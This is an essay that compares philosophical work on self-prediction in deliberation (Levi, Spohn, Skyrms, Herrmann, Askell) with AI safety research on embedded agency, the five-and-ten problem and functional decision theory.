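The program with the spurious proof also passes the test. Assuming that it takes the five, it believes that the ten pays nothing, so the five still looks best. It would fail if it counted "there is a ten-dollar bill on the table" as a fact that its choice can't affect. Skyrms acknowledges that somebody has to make this causal judgment before anyone can apply the definition.

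He had also noticed that Jeffrey's theory gives 0/0 as the value of the other acts once a deliberator is certain which act she will perform. He suggested looking at the values those acts approach as she gets closer to certainty.

Eells and Jeffrey hoped that deliberation would remove the conflict between evidential and causal decision theory. They thought the two theories should recommend the same act by the time an agent has nearly made up her mind. Skyrms used the Nice Demon to argue that this can't hold in general. As the woman becomes certain of opening the first box, the evidential values of the boxes stay at 5 and 10, while the causal values approach 5 and 0. He proved that no coherent model of deliberation whose conditional credences change smoothly can make the two theories agree from every starting point.

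Skyrms added in a footnote that if deliberation ends short of certainty, there is "ample room" for a spurious correlation between act and world to survive. Jeffrey had already reported an example from van Fraassen, a Prisoner's Dilemma against a clone. Skyrms's point is very close to what Demski and Garrabrant say about adding a little uncertainty, though he was concerned with correlations like the one in Newcomb's problem, not spurious proofs.

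Skyrms also warned that self-knowledge "flirts with paradox". In his 1990 version of the Mean Demon problem, the agent loses 50 if she does the first act and the demon predicted it, 100 if she does the second and the demon predicted that, and nothing otherwise. Neither act is ratifiable, so she can't know both that she will maximize expected utility and how she will break a tie. If she doesn't know how she will break a tie, the only credences consistent with knowing that she will maximize expected utility are 2/3 for the first act and 1/3 for the second.

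Harper came closest to the problem of the untested bet, with a two-player game. Player 1 can take a safe act worth 0.6, or choose L or R. Player 2 doesn't see which of L and R player 1 chose, and tries to match it with *l* or *r*. For player 1, L is worth 1 against *l* and 0 against *r*, while R is worth 0.8 against *l* and 0.2 against *r*.

If both players start out giving equal credence to each act, L and R are worth 0.5 each to player 1, so she moves towards the safe act. Under the Darwin rule, her credences in L and R shrink at the same rate, so player 2 never gets a reason to favour *l* over *r*, and L never becomes more attractive. The Nash rule leads to the same equilibrium, in which player 1 gets 0.6. Harper argues that rational players would instead choose L and *l*, which would give her 1. He reasons that player 1 can't intend to play R, because the best reply to it leaves her with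 only 0.2, so if she passes up the safe act, player 2 should conclude that she chose L. His remedy is to restrict the credences that rational players may start with, rather than to have player 1 try L a few times.

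## Whether citing Levi, Spohn and Skyrms would have changed the safety work

*Embedded Agency* doesn't cite Levi, Spohn, Skyrms, Rabinowicz, Joyce or Jeffrey, but other papers by MIRI researchers cite some of them. The field as a whole therefore didn't ignore these philosophers, even though the reference list of *Embedded Agency* makes it look as though the safety researchers hadn't followed their debate.

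### What the safety papers cite

The references in Soares and Fallenstein's *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* include Skyrms's "Causal Decision Theory" (1982) and a 2012 article in which Spohn argues that causal decision theorists should take only one box in Newcomb's problem. They also include "Against Causal Decision Theory" (1986) by Huw Price, who later wrote with Yang Liu about deliberation.

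Two years later, *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) proposed that an agent should treat its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and ask which output would have the best results. If two copies of a program play the Prisoner's Dilemma, both compute the same function, so on this theory each should cooperate. Yudkowsky and Soares name Spohn among their forerunners and borrow a theorem by Joyce that gives conditions under which someone's preferences fit a theory of expected utility.

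Levinstein and Soares (2020) defended the same theory in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, published in *The Journal of Philosophy*. In an earlier version, they also credited Spohn with related ideas and discussed how Joyce extended causal decision theory in 2012 to cover unstable cases.

Yudkowsky also argued with Joyce in person. The entry *Death in Damascus* on LessWrong records Yudkowsky's objection to a man whose credences settle at one half for each city. Suppose someone offers the man a ticket that costs $1 and pays $11 if he survives. He values it at 0.5 × 11 − 1 = $4.50, so he buys it. But Death predicts very well, so the man almost always dies and loses his dollar. The objection also applies to the cautious man in Skyrms's model, whose credences settle at one half too.

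A reader of *Embedded Agency* could find this work in a few steps, because Demski and Garrabrant recommend Yudkowsky and Soares as a general introduction. But the Spohn article that these papers cite is about Newcomb's problem, and he argued against assigning probabilities to acts in earlier work, from 1977. *Embedded Agency* leaves out the dispute over whether a deliberator can assign probabilities to its own options, which is the part of the philosophers' work closest to the example of the two bills.

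### Herrmann's account of control

Herrmann's *Naturalizing Decision Theory* (2023), a dissertation from the University of California, Irvine, draws on both literatures. Skyrms and Joyce were on the committee, and the Long-Term Future Fund, which also pays for AI safety research, supported the work.

Herrmann wants to describe an agent who regards herself as both part of nature and a decision-maker, and he observes that Demski and Garrabrant's embedded agent is one. His description must cover all of the agent's reasoning, including her reasoning about herself, which he calls richness, and must leave out anything she is certain is false, which he calls austerity.

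He thinks Savage's theory fails on both counts. It gives the agent no beliefs about her own acts, and it requires her to have preferences about acts she thinks are impossible, such as one that brings nuclear war if it rains tomorrow and peace if it doesn't. Jeffrey objected that to take such an act seriously, she would have to change her views about the causes of war and weather so much that her answer would be worthless.

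Herrmann applies the same requirements to the crowding-out debate. Spohn's and Levi's accounts fail the first because they leave out the agent's beliefs about what she will do. Joyce's and Hájek's accounts fail the second because they let an agent regard an act as available when she is certain she won't perform it. Herrmann describes Joyce's idea of control as "dangerously close to libertarian free will".

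Herrmann instead looks for control in the pattern of the agent's beliefs. If the choice of bill is up to her, learning something that makes a bill more attractive should make her more confident that she will take it. He calls this *desirability tracking*.

Let E be something she might learn, and let L(E) be the event that she learns E, and nothing more, before she acts. These are different, because a bill can be a forgery without her noticing. Let U(A | E) be the value she expects from act A given that E is true. A set of alternatives has *strong desirability tracking* if for each alternative A there is some possible E such that

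U(A | E) > U(B | E) for every other alternative B

P(A | L(E)) = 1

Also, if she could learn some E that would make an alternative A the best one, learning E must make her certain to choose A. E can be a trivial truth, in which case she learns nothing and A is her default act.

Herrmann also gives a weaker condition for acts that an agent can only try to perform. In the simplest case, with two alternatives, it replaces the second line with P(A | L(E)) > P(A | E). Learning E then makes the better act more likely than E alone does, but not certain. He thinks Vavova's would-be marathon runner may have this kind of control over whether she runs.

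He leaves open whether desirability tracking is enough for control or only a sign of it. It doesn't seem to be enough. Suppose a friend reads everything the woman at the table reads and always hands her the better bill. Her credences would still track desirability, but the friend would be making the choice.

### The two bills under Herrmann's test

If the woman is certain that both bills are genuine, nothing she expects to learn could make her prefer the five. She is therefore certain that she will take the ten. Herrmann agrees with Levi that she then has nothing to decide, so even this easy choice fails his test.

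It passes if she is unsure whether the ten is genuine. Suppose there is a 10% chance that it is a worthless forgery, and she will hold it up to the light. She notices half of all forgeries and never mistakes a genuine bill for a fake.

| | Probability | She takes | She gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ten is genuine | 0.90 | The ten | 10 |
| It is forged and she doesn't notice | 0.05 | The ten | 0 |
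| It is forged and she notices | 0.05 | The five | 5 |

If she learns nothing, the ten is worth (0.90 × 10 + 0.05 × 0) / 0.95 = 9.47 and the five is worth 5, so she takes the ten. If she learns that the ten is a forgery, the ten is worth 0 and the five is worth 5, so she takes the five. Both bills meet the condition. Her credence that she will take the five is 0.05 while she is still looking, and 0 or 1 once she has finished.

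Herrmann's compromise between the two sides is that the strong thesis is false of someone who still expects to learn something relevant, but Levi is right that an agent can't see more than one option at the moment of acting. Levi contrasted rational agents, who can't predict their own choices, with "rational automata", who can. Herrmann accepts that we may have to see ourselves as rational automata.

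If her eyesight improves until she notices every forgery, she never takes a forged ten, so the value of taking the ten given that it is forged is 0/0. The first line of the condition then has no value to compare with 5, and she fails the test. But seeing the bill better shouldn't make the choice any less hers, so the definition probably needs repair. Herrmann's main example avoids this difficulty because the oracle might not answer when the titan Hyperion asks whether his enemy has an ally.

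Whether the account can handle a program that knows its own code depends on what Herrmann means by an ideal reasoner. He assumes that the reasoner's credences are coherent and sets aside limits on time and computing power, although he says a full account of agency will need them. But he doesn't require her to know every mathematical truth. Like Hacking, he lets her treat a mathematical falsehood as possible until she has ruled it out, and he counts calculation as a way for her to learn.

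If the program knows everything that follows from its code, it is certain of its act and has nothing to decide. Jeffrey's theory, which Herrmann uses, then leaves the value of taking the other bill undefined, because it excludes acts with probability 0.

Now suppose the program is still working things out. Let E be the sentence that misleads it, "if the agent takes 5 it gets 5, and if it takes 10 it gets 0". Before the program has seen how E depends on its own act, it may give a little credence to the possibility that E is true and that it takes the ten. Given E, it values the five at 5 and the ten at 0. If it learns E, its code makes it take the five, and if it learns nothing, it takes the ten. The program therefore passes Herrmann's test, because its act follows what it learns about the bills, even though it can learn a spurious proof. Herrmann's requirement that whatever an agent learns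 be true doesn't rule this out, because E is true when the program takes the five.

Herrmann's test can't detect the failure in the five-and-ten problem. Herrmann designed it to show when an agent regards an act as up to her, and she can be right about that while underestimating the value of one of her acts.

His second requirement also excludes the question Demski and Garrabrant most want to answer: what the other bill would have been worth. He rejects counterfactuals about events the agent has given probability 0. When we tell a friend that she should have made a different move in a board game, he thinks we are giving her information for the next game. That seems reasonable for advice between friends, but it would help the program less, because the program can already prove that the ten pays 10 and may find the spurious proof again next time.

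### A man who defies predictions

The philosopher Amanda Askell's *Does deliberation limit prediction?* connects the crowding-out debate with the limits of computation. She imagines a machine that predicts people's acts with 99% accuracy, and a man called Bob who likes to defy it. Bob performs an act if he sees that the machine gives it a probability below 50%, and otherwise doesn't. The machine predicts Bob well as long as he never sees its predictions, but it can't show him one that comes true.

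Askell traces the conflict to three assumptions:

- Some process can correctly predict what any process will do.
- Some process always does the opposite of what it receives as a prediction.
- Someone can feed the predictions of the first process into the second.

These can't all be true. A similar argument proves that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop, and there we give up the perfect predictor. In the grandfather paradox, we usually give up the rebel instead, and conclude that a time traveller can't kill his grandfather. Askell thinks we might do the same when Bob predicts himself. If he can't avoid forming an accurate prediction between deciding and acting, he never gets a chance to rebel. She concludes that there may be acts nobody can predict, but that this might not be much to worry about.

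Bob is following a version of the chicken rule with a threshold of one half. If a program follows Nesov's rule, the predictor fails, because a sound system can't prove which bill the program will take.

Askell also uses Bob to question Joyce's claim that treating the likelihood of an act as a reason for or against it is always a fallacy. Suppose Bob would pay $6 for the pleasure of defying a prediction. If he expects to take the ten, the five is worth $5 + $6 = $11 to him and the ten is worth $10. If he expects to take the five, the ten is worth $16. So Bob has a good reason to care what he expects to do, even though caring prevents him from predicting himself correctly.

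This does link the two literatures, but Bob and the program have different problems. Bob always knows how much money is on the table, but he can't see a prediction of his choice and have it be correct. The program has a correct prediction but is wrong about what taking the ten would have paid it.

### Agents that predict themselves and still choose

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that continually predict their own actions. It extends AIXI, which Demski and Garrabrant used as their example of an agent outside its world, to agents that are part of the world. Marcus Hutter, who created AIXI, is a co-author.

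An ordinary learning agent predicts what it will observe if it takes a given action. These agents also predict their own actions. Each of their hypotheses describes a whole "universe" that includes the agent, so they start out uncertain about themselves as well as about everything else. An agent uses these predictions to plan, and prefers the action whose performance would be the best news. This is evidential decision theory, and it depends on the option-credences that the strong thesis forbids.

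Meulemans and colleagues accept those credences because an agent's own action can be evidence about similar agents. Take the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs from Critch's example, and let q be the agent's credence that the other player will make the same move, whichever move that is. Then

EU(cooperate) = 2q + 0 × (1 − q) = 2q

EU(defect) = 1 × q + 3 × (1 − q) = 3 − 2q

Cooperating is better whenever q is above 0.75. Meulemans and colleagues argue that an agent has good reason to expect this similarity. Agents may have the same origin, as two copies of one model do, or they may have arrived at the same solution to a problem. A universe with two similar agents also has a shorter description than one with two different agents, so a reasoner who favours simple hypotheses will consider similarity more likely.

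The choice between the two bills is harder to assess. The universal version of the agent starts with hypotheses covering every computable universe, including some where it takes the five and some where it takes the ten, so neither act starts with a probability of 0. But its prediction conditional on an act can still be wrong, as the cosmic-ray example showed. Meulemans and colleagues prove that if the agent's hypotheses include the true universe, its predictions converge to the truth. They also prove that several such agents approach a state where each behaves almost optimally by its own beliefs. An agent that always takes the five and expects nothing from the ten seems to fit that description, because it never tests its belief about the ten.

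The paper cites both safety research and philosophy. It takes the idea of embedded agency from Demski and Garrabrant. It also uses reflective oracles, which Fallenstein and others described in 2015. These are imaginary devices that answer questions about programs that consult the same device. The philosophers it cites include Jeffrey, Gibbard and Harper, David Lewis and Arif Ahmed.

One of its main inspirations is a 2003 paper by Spohn on "dependency equilibria", in which one player's act can be evidence about another's. In 1977, Spohn wanted to keep probabilities for acts out of decision theory, but his 2003 paper helped to inspire agents that rely on them. By then, he was defending a "reflexive" decision theory that allows causal links between the players' decision processes.

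### What earlier reading would have changed

The table compares when the main ideas appeared in each literature.

| Idea | In philosophy | In the safety work | What the philosophers could have added |
|---|---|---|---|
| The value of a ruled-out act is 0/0 | Skyrms, 1990 | Demski and Garrabrant, 2019 | Models without the ratio, such as Fishburn's |
| An agent shouldn't be certain of its act while choosing | Levi and others | Nesov's chicken rule, 2011 | A reason for the rule |
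| A misleading correlation can survive uncertainty about the act | Skyrms, 1990 | Demski and Garrabrant, 2019 | An earlier warning |
| A belief about one's act can make itself true | Velleman, 1989 | The forum post on fixed points | A developed theory and its critics |
| A valid proof can make the better act look worthless | No counterpart | Slepnev, 2012 | Nothing |
| Logical counterfactuals | Not in Levi, Spohn or Skyrms | Still open | Nothing from these three |

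Reading Levi would have saved little time on the chicken rule, which Nesov proposed before anyone had published an agent that needed it. But Levi could have given the researchers a better explanation of why they wanted it. A critic on the forum called the rule a hack, but for Levi, an option is by definition something the agent hasn't ruled out.

Fishburn's model would have removed the 0/0. The researchers would then probably have asked sooner what an agent should expect from an act its code prevents.

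Of the three, Skyrms had the most to offer. His Nice Demon is a clear example of an agent who gets the smaller amount because of what she first believed about her own act, and he published it 27 years before Garrabrant's examples of agents whose payoffs depend on their own credences. But Garrabrant's agents learn from a logical inductor, which nobody had until 2016, so his examples could hardly have appeared much earlier. Skyrms also assumes that his agent knows the payoff of each act in each state of the world, which Garrabrant's agent has to learn.

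Citing Levi might even have held the safety work back. He denied that Newcomb's problem is a proper decision problem and thought a deliberator has no use for predictions of her own choice. A researcher who accepted this might have abandoned the cases where an agent plays against a copy of itself. Those cases led to functional decision theory, and Meulemans and colleagues' agents do better than ordinary agents in them.

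None of the three philosophers considered an agent who learns what she will do from a proof about her own code. Löb published his theorem in 1955, so a philosopher could have combined it with the theory of choice. But a safety researcher who had read all of Levi, Spohn and Skyrms would still have had to discover the spurious proof independently.

The philosophers could have helped more with stating the problem. When Demski and Garrabrant ask how an agent can evaluate an action it knows it won't take, they assume that the action is still an option. Levi argues against this assumption and Hájek defends it. A paragraph on their disagreement would have shown that the question depends on what counts as an option, and that under some theories of choice it rests on a false assumption.

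### What Demski and Garrabrant were trying to do

How much the omission matters depends on the purpose of *Embedded Agency*. Demski and Garrabrant call their survey an "intellectual puzzle" and don't offer it as a strategy for making AI safe. They don't expect anyone to write AI systems in second-order logic. The survey largely reorganizes problems from an earlier research agenda by Soares and Fallenstein, who presented them as worth understanding in order to align AI systems. Demski and Garrabrant changed the emphasis because readers are tempted to connect each problem with a particular future accident. They compare their work to science and more applied alignment research to engineering, and they leave aside whether AI developers will need their work.

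Research on embedded agency only has to show that our concepts of choice stop working when the agent is part of the world, and it does show this for some of them. This answers the complaint that no practical system would choose between two bills by searching for proofs.

An engineer fixing a proof-searching program could safely ignore Levi. The missing citations are harder to excuse in work meant to find out what is confused in the idea of choosing, because philosophers have argued since the 1970s about whether a chooser can predict her own choice. Citing Spohn and Levi would also have strengthened the case. They were writing about human beings, who can't read their own code, so at least part of the confusion exists without any program or theorem.

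### What philosophers could have taken from Löb's theorem

The spurious proof would have been useful to the philosophers too. It provides the harmful self-prediction that Rabinowicz asked for, and it shows that Joyce can't protect a decision just by keeping the act's probability out of the expected utility calculation.

It also raises a problem for a position that Spohn took in 2007, which Herrmann describes. Spohn held that an agent who takes an empirical perspective can assign probabilities to her own acts, just as she can to anyone else's. When she decides, she takes a different perspective, in which her acts are "first causes" that nothing in the model explains. He drew this distinction to keep free will in a world that may be deterministic.

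The two perspectives have to share some beliefs, though, because the agent needs to know how much each bill pays. A prediction of the act can then enter the decision as a payoff, as in Joyce's case, even though the model assigns no probability to any act. Spohn would need a rule about which empirical conclusions a decision model may use, which is close to needing a theory of logical counterfactuals.

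Philosophers had few chances to notice this, because the result appeared mainly in forum posts and technical notes. Even the better-known parts of the safety work got little response. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* begins by observing that many people in the rationality community take the theory very seriously, but that academic decision theorists don't and had said little about it in public.

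*Cheating Death in Damascus* appeared in a philosophy journal. The earlier version acknowledges that a full functional decision theory needs logical counterfactuals and a way to tell when two algorithms are similar. It leaves both for future work because the theory's recommendations are clear without them in the cases it discusses. A philosopher who came to the safety work through this paper would have found that it postponed logical counterfactuals, the topic closest to the five-and-ten problem.
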